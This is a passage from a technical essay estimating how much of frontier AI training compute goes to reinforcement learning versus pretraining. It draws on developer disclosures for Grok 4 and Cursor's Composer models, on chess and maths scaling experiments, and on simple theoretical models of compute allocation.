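xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 produced the strongest suggestion from any large developer that RL had caught up with pretraining. The opening slide of the launch presentation indicated that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3, plus a much larger amount of RL, and many people took it to mean that the two were now about equal. The slide didn't give units. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, xAI used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to refine the model's reasoning "at pretraining scale".

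xAI's spoken claims conflict. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for RL as Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said the cluster provided ten times more RL compute than any rival model had, but xAI could hardly have known this because its rivals had published so little. Elon Musk said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

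Musk's statement can't refer to total compute if the slide was right about pretraining. Let *P* be the pretraining compute that both models received and *r* the RL compute of Grok 3. Grok 3's total is then *P* + *r* and Grok 4's is *P* + 10*r*. For the second total to be ten times the first:

$$P + 10r = 10(P + r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 9P = 0$$

Musk seems to have meant the second order of magnitude as growth in RL alone, since otherwise Grok 4 would have needed no pretraining at all. In that case, Grok 4's RL compute matched its pretraining compute only if Grok 3's RL had already used 10% as much compute as its pretraining. xAI hasn't said whether it had.

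"Pretraining scale" is also imprecise. If it means equal chip-hours, RL would account for only about 30% of the combined FLOP, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilization ranges. Quantum Zeitgeist also reports that xAI made its training compute six times more efficient. If the tenfold claim included that improvement, raw compute would have less than doubled. There is no particular reason to think xAI counted this way, but the public claims don't rule it out.

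Outside estimates of Grok 4's total training compute can't show how much went to RL. Epoch AI estimates the total at 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Subtracting Grok 3's pretraining from that total to find the RL compute therefore only recovers Epoch AI's assumptions. The estimate is also rough. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which over 246 million hours implies that the chips averaged about 56% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, far above what Epoch AI assumes elsewhere even for pretraining. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could explain part of the gap.

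The evidence makes it fairly likely that RL took a large share of the chip-hours used to train Grok 4, but it isn't enough to conclude that RL took more than half. RL's share of training FLOP was probably well below half.

A month before the launch, Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that laboratories generally spent little on RL relative to pretraining, that RL used fewer FLOP, and that RL compute for the year was still in the range of tens of thousands of GPUs. A single pretraining run could occupy several tens of thousands at once. Their article argues that RL is about to become enormous, so they had no motive to understate its size at the time.

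### Composer 1.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) states explicitly that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Performance on its internal coding benchmark kept rising as RL continued, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. The announcement gives no FLOP figures and doesn't name the base model.

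If nearly all of the post-training was RL, the two statements together imply that Composer 1's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining, since 20 times as much RL exceeded the pretraining run. DeepSeek's first reasoning model had a similar ratio, 3.8% in chip-hours. Cursor seems to have started from a ratio that was ordinary for 2025 and multiplied it by 20 within a few months.

It isn't certain that RL took more than half of Composer 1.5's total training compute. Cursor said that post-training compute "surpasses" pretraining compute, which could mean by a tenth or by a factor of three. If post-training used 1.1 times as much compute as pretraining, and RL was 90% of post-training, then RL's share of the total would be 0.99/2.1, or 47%. I'd guess that RL passed half or came very close, since Cursor describes the whole release as the result of scaling RL.

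The extra RL improved the model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* later tested the whole series on a newer version of Cursor's benchmark, where Composer 1 scored 38.0 and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairing software in several programming languages, the score rose from 56.9 to 65.9. Composer 1.5 had also learned to reason before answering and to summarize its own work when it ran out of context, so more RL wasn't the only change. Still, a gain of six to nine points is modest for a twentyfold increase in RL. Cursor's next model, released six weeks later, used a different base model.

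### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Robinson was answering a complaint that Cursor had relabelled another company's model, so he had a strong incentive to stress Cursor's contribution. But he gave a specific number, which Moonshot could partly check, and Cursor's engineers would have known if it was false. Digital Applied (2026) refers to compute spent on "the final model", which suggests that he left out experiments.

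The remaining three quarters included continued pretraining and SFT as well as RL. Neither the main text of *Composer 2 Technical Report* nor Rush's summary in *A technical report on Composer 2* gives the share of compute each one used.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* openly names the base model this time, and it is the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's product page says that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that splits the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that turned it into Kimi K2.5. BestHub is a weak source, but its numbers are consistent with Cursor's.

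The published figures are enough to estimate how much of Cursor's part was RL. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the pretraining of Kimi K2 took about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If this is 7.5% of the total compute used to train Composer 2.5, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cursor's training used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ of it. For RL to have taken less than half of the total, Cursor's continued pretraining and SFT would have had to take at least 35%, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same compute per token, that is about 72 trillion tokens, nearly five times Kimi K2's whole training corpus. It seems unlikely that Cursor assembled that much text, most of it code.

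The same calculation for Composer 2, whose base model took a quarter of the compute, gives about 31 trillion tokens. This is less implausible, but still at least three times what Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to use for mid-training. So RL probably took more than half of the compute behind Composer 2, and very probably did for Composer 2.5.

This conclusion could change if Cursor measured compute in chip-hours rather than FLOP. FLOP is more likely, because Cursor could calculate Moonshot's FLOP from public figures, as above, but would have had no easy way to learn Moonshot's chip-hours. If Cursor did compare chip-hours, and RL ran at half the utilization of pretraining, 85% of the chip-hours would still be about 74% of the FLOP. At a seventh of the utilization, it would be only 45%.

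What counts as RL is also a little unclear in Composer 2.5's training. When the model made a specific mistake during a rollout, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to match the changed probabilities without the hint. This is a form of on-policy distillation, but it takes place inside the RL run, so it seems reasonable to count it with RL.

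The number of training tasks a developer discloses is a very poor guide to how much compute it used. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. By the same arithmetic, though, the compute for its own training less than doubled, from about 3 times the base model's compute to about 5.7 times. Some of that increase may have gone to continued pretraining, which Cursor seems to have redone with a different optimizer.

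### Why a frontier laboratory may look different

Cursor's results show that RL can use more compute than pretraining and still improve a model, but not that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has reached that point, mainly because Cursor's base models are small by those companies' standards. If Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is about right, all the training that Cursor added to Composer 2.5 would come to around 7% of Grok 4's total, so RL that takes most of the compute for a model built on Kimi K2.5 would be a minor stage in training a model on Grok 4's scale.

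Cursor also trains for a single domain where automatic grading works well, and it can see from its product which tasks programmers bring. A laboratory that builds a general model has to pay for pretraining on everything else too, and it may choose a larger base model because many later models will share it. Cursor starts from a finished base model, so it spends only on the training that follows.

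Cursor is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the new model would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. RL would need over 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to take half of that, about six times all the compute Cursor added to Composer 2.5. RL's share could therefore fall even if the amount of RL rises several times over. If Cursor publishes how the compute was split, the model would be the best test so far of whether the Composer pattern holds at frontier scale.

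### Google, Qwen and a data vendor

Kourabi and Patel give the most specific numbers for Google and Alibaba. They estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely under 5% of its pretraining compute at launch, and that Google raised it for Gemini 3 but kept it small relative to other laboratories. They put post-training compute for Alibaba's Qwen at around 5% of pretraining compute, and say that most Chinese laboratories are still early in scaling RL. They don't show how they reached any of these figures.

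There is still some reason to take the numbers seriously, because a low figure for Google, one of the strongest developers, is awkward for SemiAnalysis's own thesis. SemiAnalysis had argued since June 2025 that scaling RL was the critical path to better models, and the January article says that events had confirmed this. Kourabi and Patel concede, however, that Google, Anthropic and xAI all gained a lot from larger pretraining. If the numbers are even roughly right, RL's share of the industry's training compute was far below half at the start of 2026, because Google's budget is among the largest.

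Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* seems to point the other way, claiming that post-training has grown so much that its cost is becoming comparable to that of pretraining. But it relies on Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, which the article's author helped copy-edit, so it isn't a separate estimate. That analysis says only that post-training could not keep growing at the rate it was then growing for much more than a year before reaching the limits of total budgets.

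*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports a figure from Scale AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's products for agents and RL environments, says that RL is involved in more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Despite the headline, this figure covers only one vendor's work. That work includes very little pretraining, since developers collect most pretraining text themselves rather than hiring contractors to write it, so the shift Rane describes is mostly from one kind of post-training to another. The figure also doesn't measure compute, because a project with a few hundred difficult tasks may lead to more or less compute use than one with a million example answers.

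Scale's mix of customers had also changed. Meta had absorbed much of the company, and Kourabi and Patel report that several laboratories stopped buying from it as a result. Some of the swing towards RL could therefore reflect which clients remained. Rane also told Kantrowitz that RL needs much more compute than earlier kinds of training. That may be true of each task, but Rane sells RL environments, and his claim is not evidence of how much compute RL uses in total. His figure does support the conclusion that developers' demand for RL tasks grew quickly between the summer of 2025 and February 2026.

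### What is still missing

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed how much RL compute went into any of their flagship models, which is the most useful number still missing. Developers more often disclose the number of tasks, which is not enough to calculate compute. For example, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. With 8 attempts per task and 20,000 tokens per attempt, one pass over the tasks would generate about 4 billion tokens. With 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens, it would generate about 160 billion, or 40 times as many. Both settings are plausible for difficult coding work.

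Some RL compute may not appear in any training budget. Patel and Kourabi say they know of at least one laboratory that, when customer demand is low, uses chips reserved for serving customers to generate synthetic data for its RL pipeline. The company has to own those chips for peak hours anyway, so the extra compute is nearly free. An outsider who estimates RL compute from the size of a training cluster would miss it.

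Figures for total training compute are also missing for the newest closed models. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's overview of its research still listed it as the largest known training run. In the same overview, Epoch reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either developers have fallen behind the trend or they have trained models whose training compute outsiders can't establish. In the second case, outsiders couldn't calculate RL's share of the total even if a developer disclosed its RL compute precisely.

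## Experiments on dividing compute between pretraining and RL

Developers' disclosures show how they split their compute, but not whether another split would have given a better model. Testing that requires varying the compute used for both stages and comparing models trained with the same total. Each combination needs its own RL run, which takes a lot of compute, so researchers have more often held one stage fixed and varied the other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both, and used less compute by training small models on chess instead of language.

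### The ceiling on a single RL run

Khatri and colleagues fixed the base model and varied the RL, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights and a collection of maths problems. Their S-shaped curve has the formula

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *R_C* is the model's success rate on 1,000 problems held out from training, after *C* GPU-hours of RL, and *R*₀ is its success rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. *C*_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A better recipe can raise the ceiling or approach the same ceiling with less compute.

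The last column of this table follows from the fitted values in the other three.

| Run | Ceiling *A* | *B* | *C*_mid (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| the same, with longer answers | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | about 36,000 |
| the same, with larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
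| Llama 4 Scout, a larger base model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | about 16,000 |

Khatri and colleagues' run with larger batches used 100,000 GPU-hours. It had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, according to the fitted curve, so the second half of the compute produced about a twentieth of the improvement. Fitting the curve to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and fitting it to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within the margin of 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

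Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of the same run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual success rate levelled off near 65%.

RL's share of compute need not stop growing once runs get close to their ceilings, because each ceiling applies only to one base model, one recipe and one set of problems, which the model saw repeatedly during training. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Longer answers also raised the ceiling, though the run then needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to it.

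The larger base model had the highest ceiling of all, and it overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This favours putting compute into pretraining, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, so it can't show whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile. Khatri and colleagues say a next step is a scaling law that includes pretraining compute.

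### A chess version of the whole pipeline

Chess suits this kind of experiment because very small models can learn to play it reasonably well and a program can check every move. Shen and colleagues reproduced each stage of language-model training. They pretrained models on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They encoded each move as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check.

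SFT used 33,000 chess puzzles with worked reasoning. The reasoning listed possible continuations of the game, followed by the best one, and contained no natural language. RL then used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle and a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution.

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights. For four of these sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million), they took copies after different amounts of pretraining and ran RL on them for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

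The experiments measured compute in FLOP, counting the usual 6 operations per weight for each token of pretraining and 10 for each token of RL. The 10 includes 2 for running a reference copy of the model, which is used to keep RL from changing the trained model too much.

RL's share would probably be much higher in chip-hours than in FLOP. Running 2,000 steps of RL on the 50-million-weight model took about 160 H200 chip-hours. Even if every rollout had used its full allowance of 3,072 tokens, the chips would have averaged only about 1% of their peak speed. If pretraining achieved ten times that utilization, an RL share of 28% in FLOP would be about 80% in chip-hours.

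### What the runs showed

With a fixed total budget for one model, stopping pretraining early leaves more compute for RL, but RL then starts from a weaker model. For each budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the stopping point that gave the highest final pass@1, which is the chance that a single attempt at a puzzle succeeds.

At small budgets, the best results came from using nearly all the compute for pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for weak pretraining. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and RL's best share of compute grew. For the model with 20 million weights, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

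Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to all 36 runs, so that they could estimate the score of combinations they hadn't trained:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, after RL |
| *N* | number of weights in the model |
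| *T* | number of pretraining tokens |
| *L*_pt | pretraining loss: how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen (lower is better) |
| *C*_RL | RL compute, in FLOP |
| *C*_ref | a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP |
| *f* | the score that a model with a given pretraining loss reaches after *C*_ref of RL |
| *g* | the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute |

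Pretraining enters the formula twice. It lowers the loss, which raises *f*, and it also makes RL more productive by raising *g*.

The fitted version of *f* is

$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

so a fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the expected score from 14% to 24%. Shen and colleagues estimate that no amount of pretraining could bring the loss below about 0.41, because human moves are partly unpredictable. At that loss, *f* is about 68%.

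They modelled *g* as a linear function of log *T* and log *N*, and the number of tokens had the larger effect. A tenfold increase in pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

The formula predicts scores fairly well within the range of the experiments. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points, or 1 point if they supplied the measured pretraining loss. When they left out every run at 680 million weights and predicted those scores from smaller models, the error rose to nearly 5 points.

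### The best split according to the formula

To find the best split, Shen and colleagues combined this formula with another that predicts pretraining loss from *N* and *T*. They calculated scores for 13 model sizes, 260 total budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, and about 400 ways of dividing each budget. RL's ideal share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-weight model became the best size to train, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-weight model did.

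The fitted shares rise more slowly than the measured range of 5% to 32% because they assume that the developer moves to a larger model when the budget allows, and a larger model can make use of more pretraining. The measured range follows a single small model as its budget grows, and a small model eventually has little left to gain from more pretraining. The measured range better describes a company that has to work with a given base model, while the fitted shares better describe a laboratory that chooses its own model size.

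At the best split, compute is divided between RL and pretraining in proportion to how much a tenfold increase in each would raise the score. An RL share of 28% therefore means that ten times more RL compute would have raised the score about 40% as much as ten times more pretraining compute (28/72 ≈ 0.4).

The exact percentages are less certain than the rise. Splits near the best one score almost the same, and the choice of *C*_ref can move the optimum by a few percentage points. But when Shen and colleagues plotted all the splits that scored within half a percentage point of the best, the whole range rose with total compute.

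These experiments may also overstate the value of RL. SFT with worked reasoning gave lower pass@1 than SFT on the answers alone, but Shen and colleagues started all their RL runs from models trained with reasoning because those models found a wider variety of correct solutions. Part of RL's gain may therefore have come from recovering accuracy that the models had lost in SFT.

### A partial check on mathematics

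Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a language model of about a billion weights, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 copies of the model at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, gave each the same SFT, and ran RL on maths problems for up to 3,000 steps. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and copies with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

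The relationship between the two stages therefore isn't limited to chess. But this experiment used only one model size, and Shen and colleagues didn't use it to calculate the best split of compute, so the 20% and 28% figures come only from chess.

Two other studies examine how to divide compute within RL. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of rollouts per problem increases with the compute available for generating them, then levels off at a point that depends on the model and the problems. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds RL compute roughly constant and compares using it for a larger model, more rollouts, more updates or better grading. Both could help a developer get more from a large amount of RL compute, which would make a larger RL share more attractive. However, neither measures what the same compute would have achieved in pretraining.

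### Whether RL sharpens or extends a model's abilities

The best split also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Shen and colleagues measured both pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. RL raised pass@1 at every model size they tested, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

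RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16. For example, suppose a model solves each of two puzzles on 30% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is over 99%. If RL raises its success rate to 95% on one puzzle and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but average pass@16 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second puzzle.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Shen and colleagues describe three positions from 2025. Yue and colleagues found that base models equal or beat their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts, and argued that RL mostly sharpens a model, making it choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues observed sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

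Whether RL adds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones affects how far its share of compute can usefully grow. If it only sharpens them, it stops helping once the model reliably finds the best solutions it can already produce, and further progress has to come from pretraining. If it can add new abilities, a developer could keep benefiting from more RL compute for longer.

Researchers can examine this directly in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues did this for one model with 50 million weights, before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also often reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred.

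They also tested whether RL had simply exaggerated the model's existing preferences by the same factor everywhere. At best, this explained only about 17% of the change in the probabilities.

So uniform sharpening is a poor description of what happened, but this doesn't prove that RL created new abilities. A move with a 4% probability would still turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so one could fairly argue that the model was already able to find it before RL. The model's reasoning also grew broader during RL but hardly any deeper, and it still rarely found lines of play longer than five moves.

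*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* suggests that SFT explains part of the disagreement. In this study, RL after SFT raised pass@1 on grade-school maths but slightly lowered pass@32, as the sharpening view predicts. RL applied directly to the base model raised both. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so it had less to discover during RL.

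If that is right, the flat pass@16 in the chess experiments may be partly due to SFT, which came before every RL run. But direct RL started from a lower pass@32 and so had more room to improve. Copies pretrained on at least 10 billion tokens ended at about the same pass@32 by either route. It therefore seems safer to say that RL can find solutions that SFT would otherwise have supplied than to say that it goes further than SFT.

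Examples did better in one clear case. SFT on about 23 different solutions to each question beat both direct RL and SFT followed by RL on pass@32. But few developers have that many good solutions to hard problems, and direct RL needs only the final answers.

### Starting RL before pretraining is finished

In the same study, direct RL already matched SFT followed by RL on grade-school maths after 10 billion of the planned 50 billion pretraining tokens. The researchers trained every model until it stopped improving and didn't compare the runs at equal compute, so the result shows that early RL works, but not that it is a better use of compute than more pretraining. It is therefore compatible with the chess result that RL is a poor use of compute on a weakly pretrained model.

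The researchers tried two changes to pretraining to increase the gain from direct RL on competition problems. The first was to use a model with 4 billion weights instead of 1 billion, which took about four times as much pretraining compute. The larger model scored higher both before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the small model. The second was to add 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the small model's pretraining. This took only about 20% more compute and made the gain from RL substantially larger.

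This agrees with the chess formula, in which pretraining tokens increase the return on RL more than model size does. It also casts doubt on the idea of a single best split, because the same amount of pretraining can prepare a model well or badly for RL. A developer that chooses its pretraining data with RL in mind should find it worthwhile to do more RL.

The researchers also tried computing an RL update and an SFT update at every step and averaging them. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one example solution per question, but pass@1 was lower.

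### Why the chess percentages don't carry over to frontier models

The rise from 20% to 28% can be extended to estimate when RL's share would reach half, but the extrapolation is speculative. In the chess experiments, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.63, so going from 50 million to 680 million weights corresponds to about 70 times more compute. With the common rule of 20 pretraining tokens per weight, the larger model becomes the best choice somewhere near 10²⁰ FLOP. If RL's share kept rising by eight percentage points for every 70-fold increase in compute, it would reach 50% at around 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 50 times that, so if the trend held, RL should already take most of the compute at the largest laboratories.

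That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. It extends the trend over five more orders of magnitude, even though leaving out just the largest model size more than doubled the formula's error. Shen and colleagues limit their own projections to the range of compute they observed and warn that the trend may change at larger scale.

The formula also sets no upper limit on the score that RL can reach. Shen and colleagues use a straight line in the logarithm of compute because most of their runs were too short to show where the S-shaped curve flattens. Suppose a model solves 60% of the puzzles and gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in RL compute. After five such increases, the line gives a score of 110%. The real gain from RL would shrink well before that point, and the formula would then allocate too much compute to RL.

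Shen and colleagues could estimate actual ceilings only for the model with 20 million weights. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for copies with a lower pretraining loss. More pretraining is therefore one way to make further RL worthwhile as RL approaches its ceiling, which works against a steady rise in RL's share of compute.

The benefit of more pretraining also runs out faster in chess than in language. With model size fixed, training on ten times as many tokens divides the data-dependent part of the loss by nearly 5 in chess, but by only about 2 in the language models of an earlier scaling study. Pretraining should therefore stay useful for longer in language, which would leave RL with a smaller share of compute than in chess at the same stage. Chess also has a vocabulary of 81 tokens and perfect grading, and players need no general knowledge of the world. A language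 model has to learn a great deal in pretraining that no RL task would teach it.

Other differences favour RL. A language-model developer can keep adding new kinds of tasks, while RL for the chess models used a single collection of puzzles. Khatri and colleagues also found that better recipes can raise the performance ceiling for the same base model.

The experiments therefore moderately support the view that RL's best share of compute grows with the total budget, at least when the aim is to succeed on the first attempt. They are much weaker evidence of how large that share should be at a frontier laboratory. The measured and fitted optima are all at or below about a third of FLOP, but they all come from small chess models.

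Cursor's much higher RL share for Composer 2.5 is compatible with these results, because the chess optimum applies to a developer that pays for both pretraining and RL and can choose a larger model instead of more RL.

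## Theoretical arguments about the returns to RL

Shen and colleagues found the best compute split for chess models by fitting a formula to 36 runs. Nobody has published such a fit for a frontier language model, but one can assume a simple formula and work out when a developer who allocates training compute well would give most of it to RL. The best-known arguments about RL's efficiency are about how fast AI will progress. RL's share of compute is a separate question, because a less efficient RL stage should sometimes get more compute.

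### When RL should get the larger part

Let *P* be pretraining compute and *R* be RL compute. Suppose that every doubling of *P* improves the model by a fixed amount, and so does every doubling of *R*:

$$\text{performance} = a\ln P + b\ln R$$

With the total fixed, moving one unit of compute from pretraining to RL gains about *b*/*R* and loses about *a*/*P*. The best split is where the two are equal:

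$$\frac{b}{R} = \frac{a}{P} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{R}{P+R} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

RL should therefore take more than half of the compute only if *b* is larger than *a*, that is, if doubling RL compute helps more than doubling pretraining compute. This condition doesn't depend on the total budget, so under this formula a larger budget would never bring the crossover closer.

Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth 12 points on some test and a tenfold increase in RL is worth 8. The best RL share is then 8/20, or 40%. A developer that starts with 1% of its compute in RL can double that amount by moving another 1% of the budget, which gains 2.4 points from RL and loses about 0.05 from pretraining. RL could therefore have looked like a much better use of extra compute in 2025 even if pretraining had the better returns overall. Scores also change little near the optimum. Going to 50%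 instead of 40% loses less than 0.2 points, so a laboratory could pass 50% through a small misjudgement and hardly notice.

Scaling studies often describe the error that remains instead of the score. Suppose pretraining and RL each remove a different kind of error, and each kind falls as a power of the compute spent on it:

$$\text{error} = A P^{-\alpha} + B R^{-\beta}$$

Setting the marginal gains equal again gives

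$$\alpha A P^{-(\alpha+1)} = \beta B R^{-(\beta+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \propto P^{(\alpha+1)/(\beta+1)}$$

Now the share depends on the budget. If α is larger than β, the best *R* grows faster than *P*, and RL's share rises towards 100%. This happens even though RL has the worse returns, because more pretraining quickly removes the errors that pretraining can fix, and most of the remaining errors are ones that only RL can fix, slowly.

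This table starts from an RL share of 20% and uses exponents of 0.3 and 0.1, which are chosen only for illustration.

| Growth in pretraining compute | RL share if α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 | RL share if α = 0.1 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 20% |
| 10× | 28% | 15% |
| 100× | 37% | 11% |
| 1,000× | 47% | 8% |
| 10,000× | 57% | 6% |

In the middle column, RL reaches half of training compute once total compute has grown about 3,300-fold, which would take five years at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports. RL's share rises slowly even with exponents this far apart. The tenfold jumps in RL compute in 2025 look much more like developers correcting a share that had been far too low than like this gradual rise.

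The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two stages remove different errors. If both work on the same errors, so that the error is proportional to *P*^(−α) *R*^(−β), taking logarithms gives the first formula again, with a best RL share of β/(α+β). With exponents of 0.3 and 0.1, that share is 25% at every budget, whereas if the stages remove different errors, the same exponents imply that RL should eventually take nearly all the compute. Real training is probably a mixture of the two cases, since RL needs the skills that pretraining provides but also teaches things that web text rarely shows, such as recovering from a failed command.

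### How much information a rollout carries

The most quoted argument that RL is inefficient is in AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Oxford researcher Toby Ord. It compares how much a model can learn from a token of pretraining with how much it can learn from a token of RL.

Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A model that already knows the language can guess most of the next token, so each token has only about 3 bits left to teach it for most of pretraining. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model learns one thing per rollout, which is whether it passed. If it passes with probability *p*, the information in the result is at most

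$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and less when the result is easier to predict, regardless of the number of tokens in the rollout. The last column below assumes rollouts of 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers reasonable for the first generation of reasoning models.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Tokens generated per bit |
|---|---|---|
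| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 880,000 |

An attempt at a task gives as little information when the model succeeds 99% of the time as when it succeeds 1% of the time, so RL is also inefficient for making a model more reliable at things it can already do. Longer tasks provide even less information per token. Ord guesses that a coding agent working at the limit of o3's abilities might generate a million tokens per attempt, so a token of RL would carry around a millionth as much information as a token of pretraining.

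R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, shows how little information RL needs to turn a base model into a reasoning model. Its 5.3 million rollouts could have taught it at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, whereas the pretraining of its base model offered about 5.5 terabytes at 3 bits per token.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may fall well short of them in either stage. A grader can also give partial credit, and knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His best guess is that RL, because it provides less information, will make models very good at the tasks developers train for but give them fewer surprising abilities elsewhere. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at single games through RL, but practice at one Atari game usually made it harder to learn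 another.

The argument has surprisingly little to say about how to divide compute. Suppose RL is *k* times less efficient than it might have been, so that *R* units of RL do the work of *R*/*k*. In the logarithmic formula,

$$b\ln(R/k) = b\ln R - b\ln k$$

and the last term is a constant. The model ends up worse, but the best split stays exactly where it was, even if *k* is a million. RL's best share falls only if its efficiency gets worse *as RL compute grows*.

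Longer rollouts could cause that. R1-Zero's answers grew from around 500 tokens to around 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps. If the length of a rollout rises in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, the total number of tokens rises with the square of the number of rollouts, and 100 times the compute produces only 10 times as many rollouts. This would halve *b*. In the example with 12 and 8 points, the best RL share would fall from 40% to 25%. A developer can limit the effect by training models to reason more briefly, though harder tasks tend to need more steps.

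### Better-aimed bits and denser feedback

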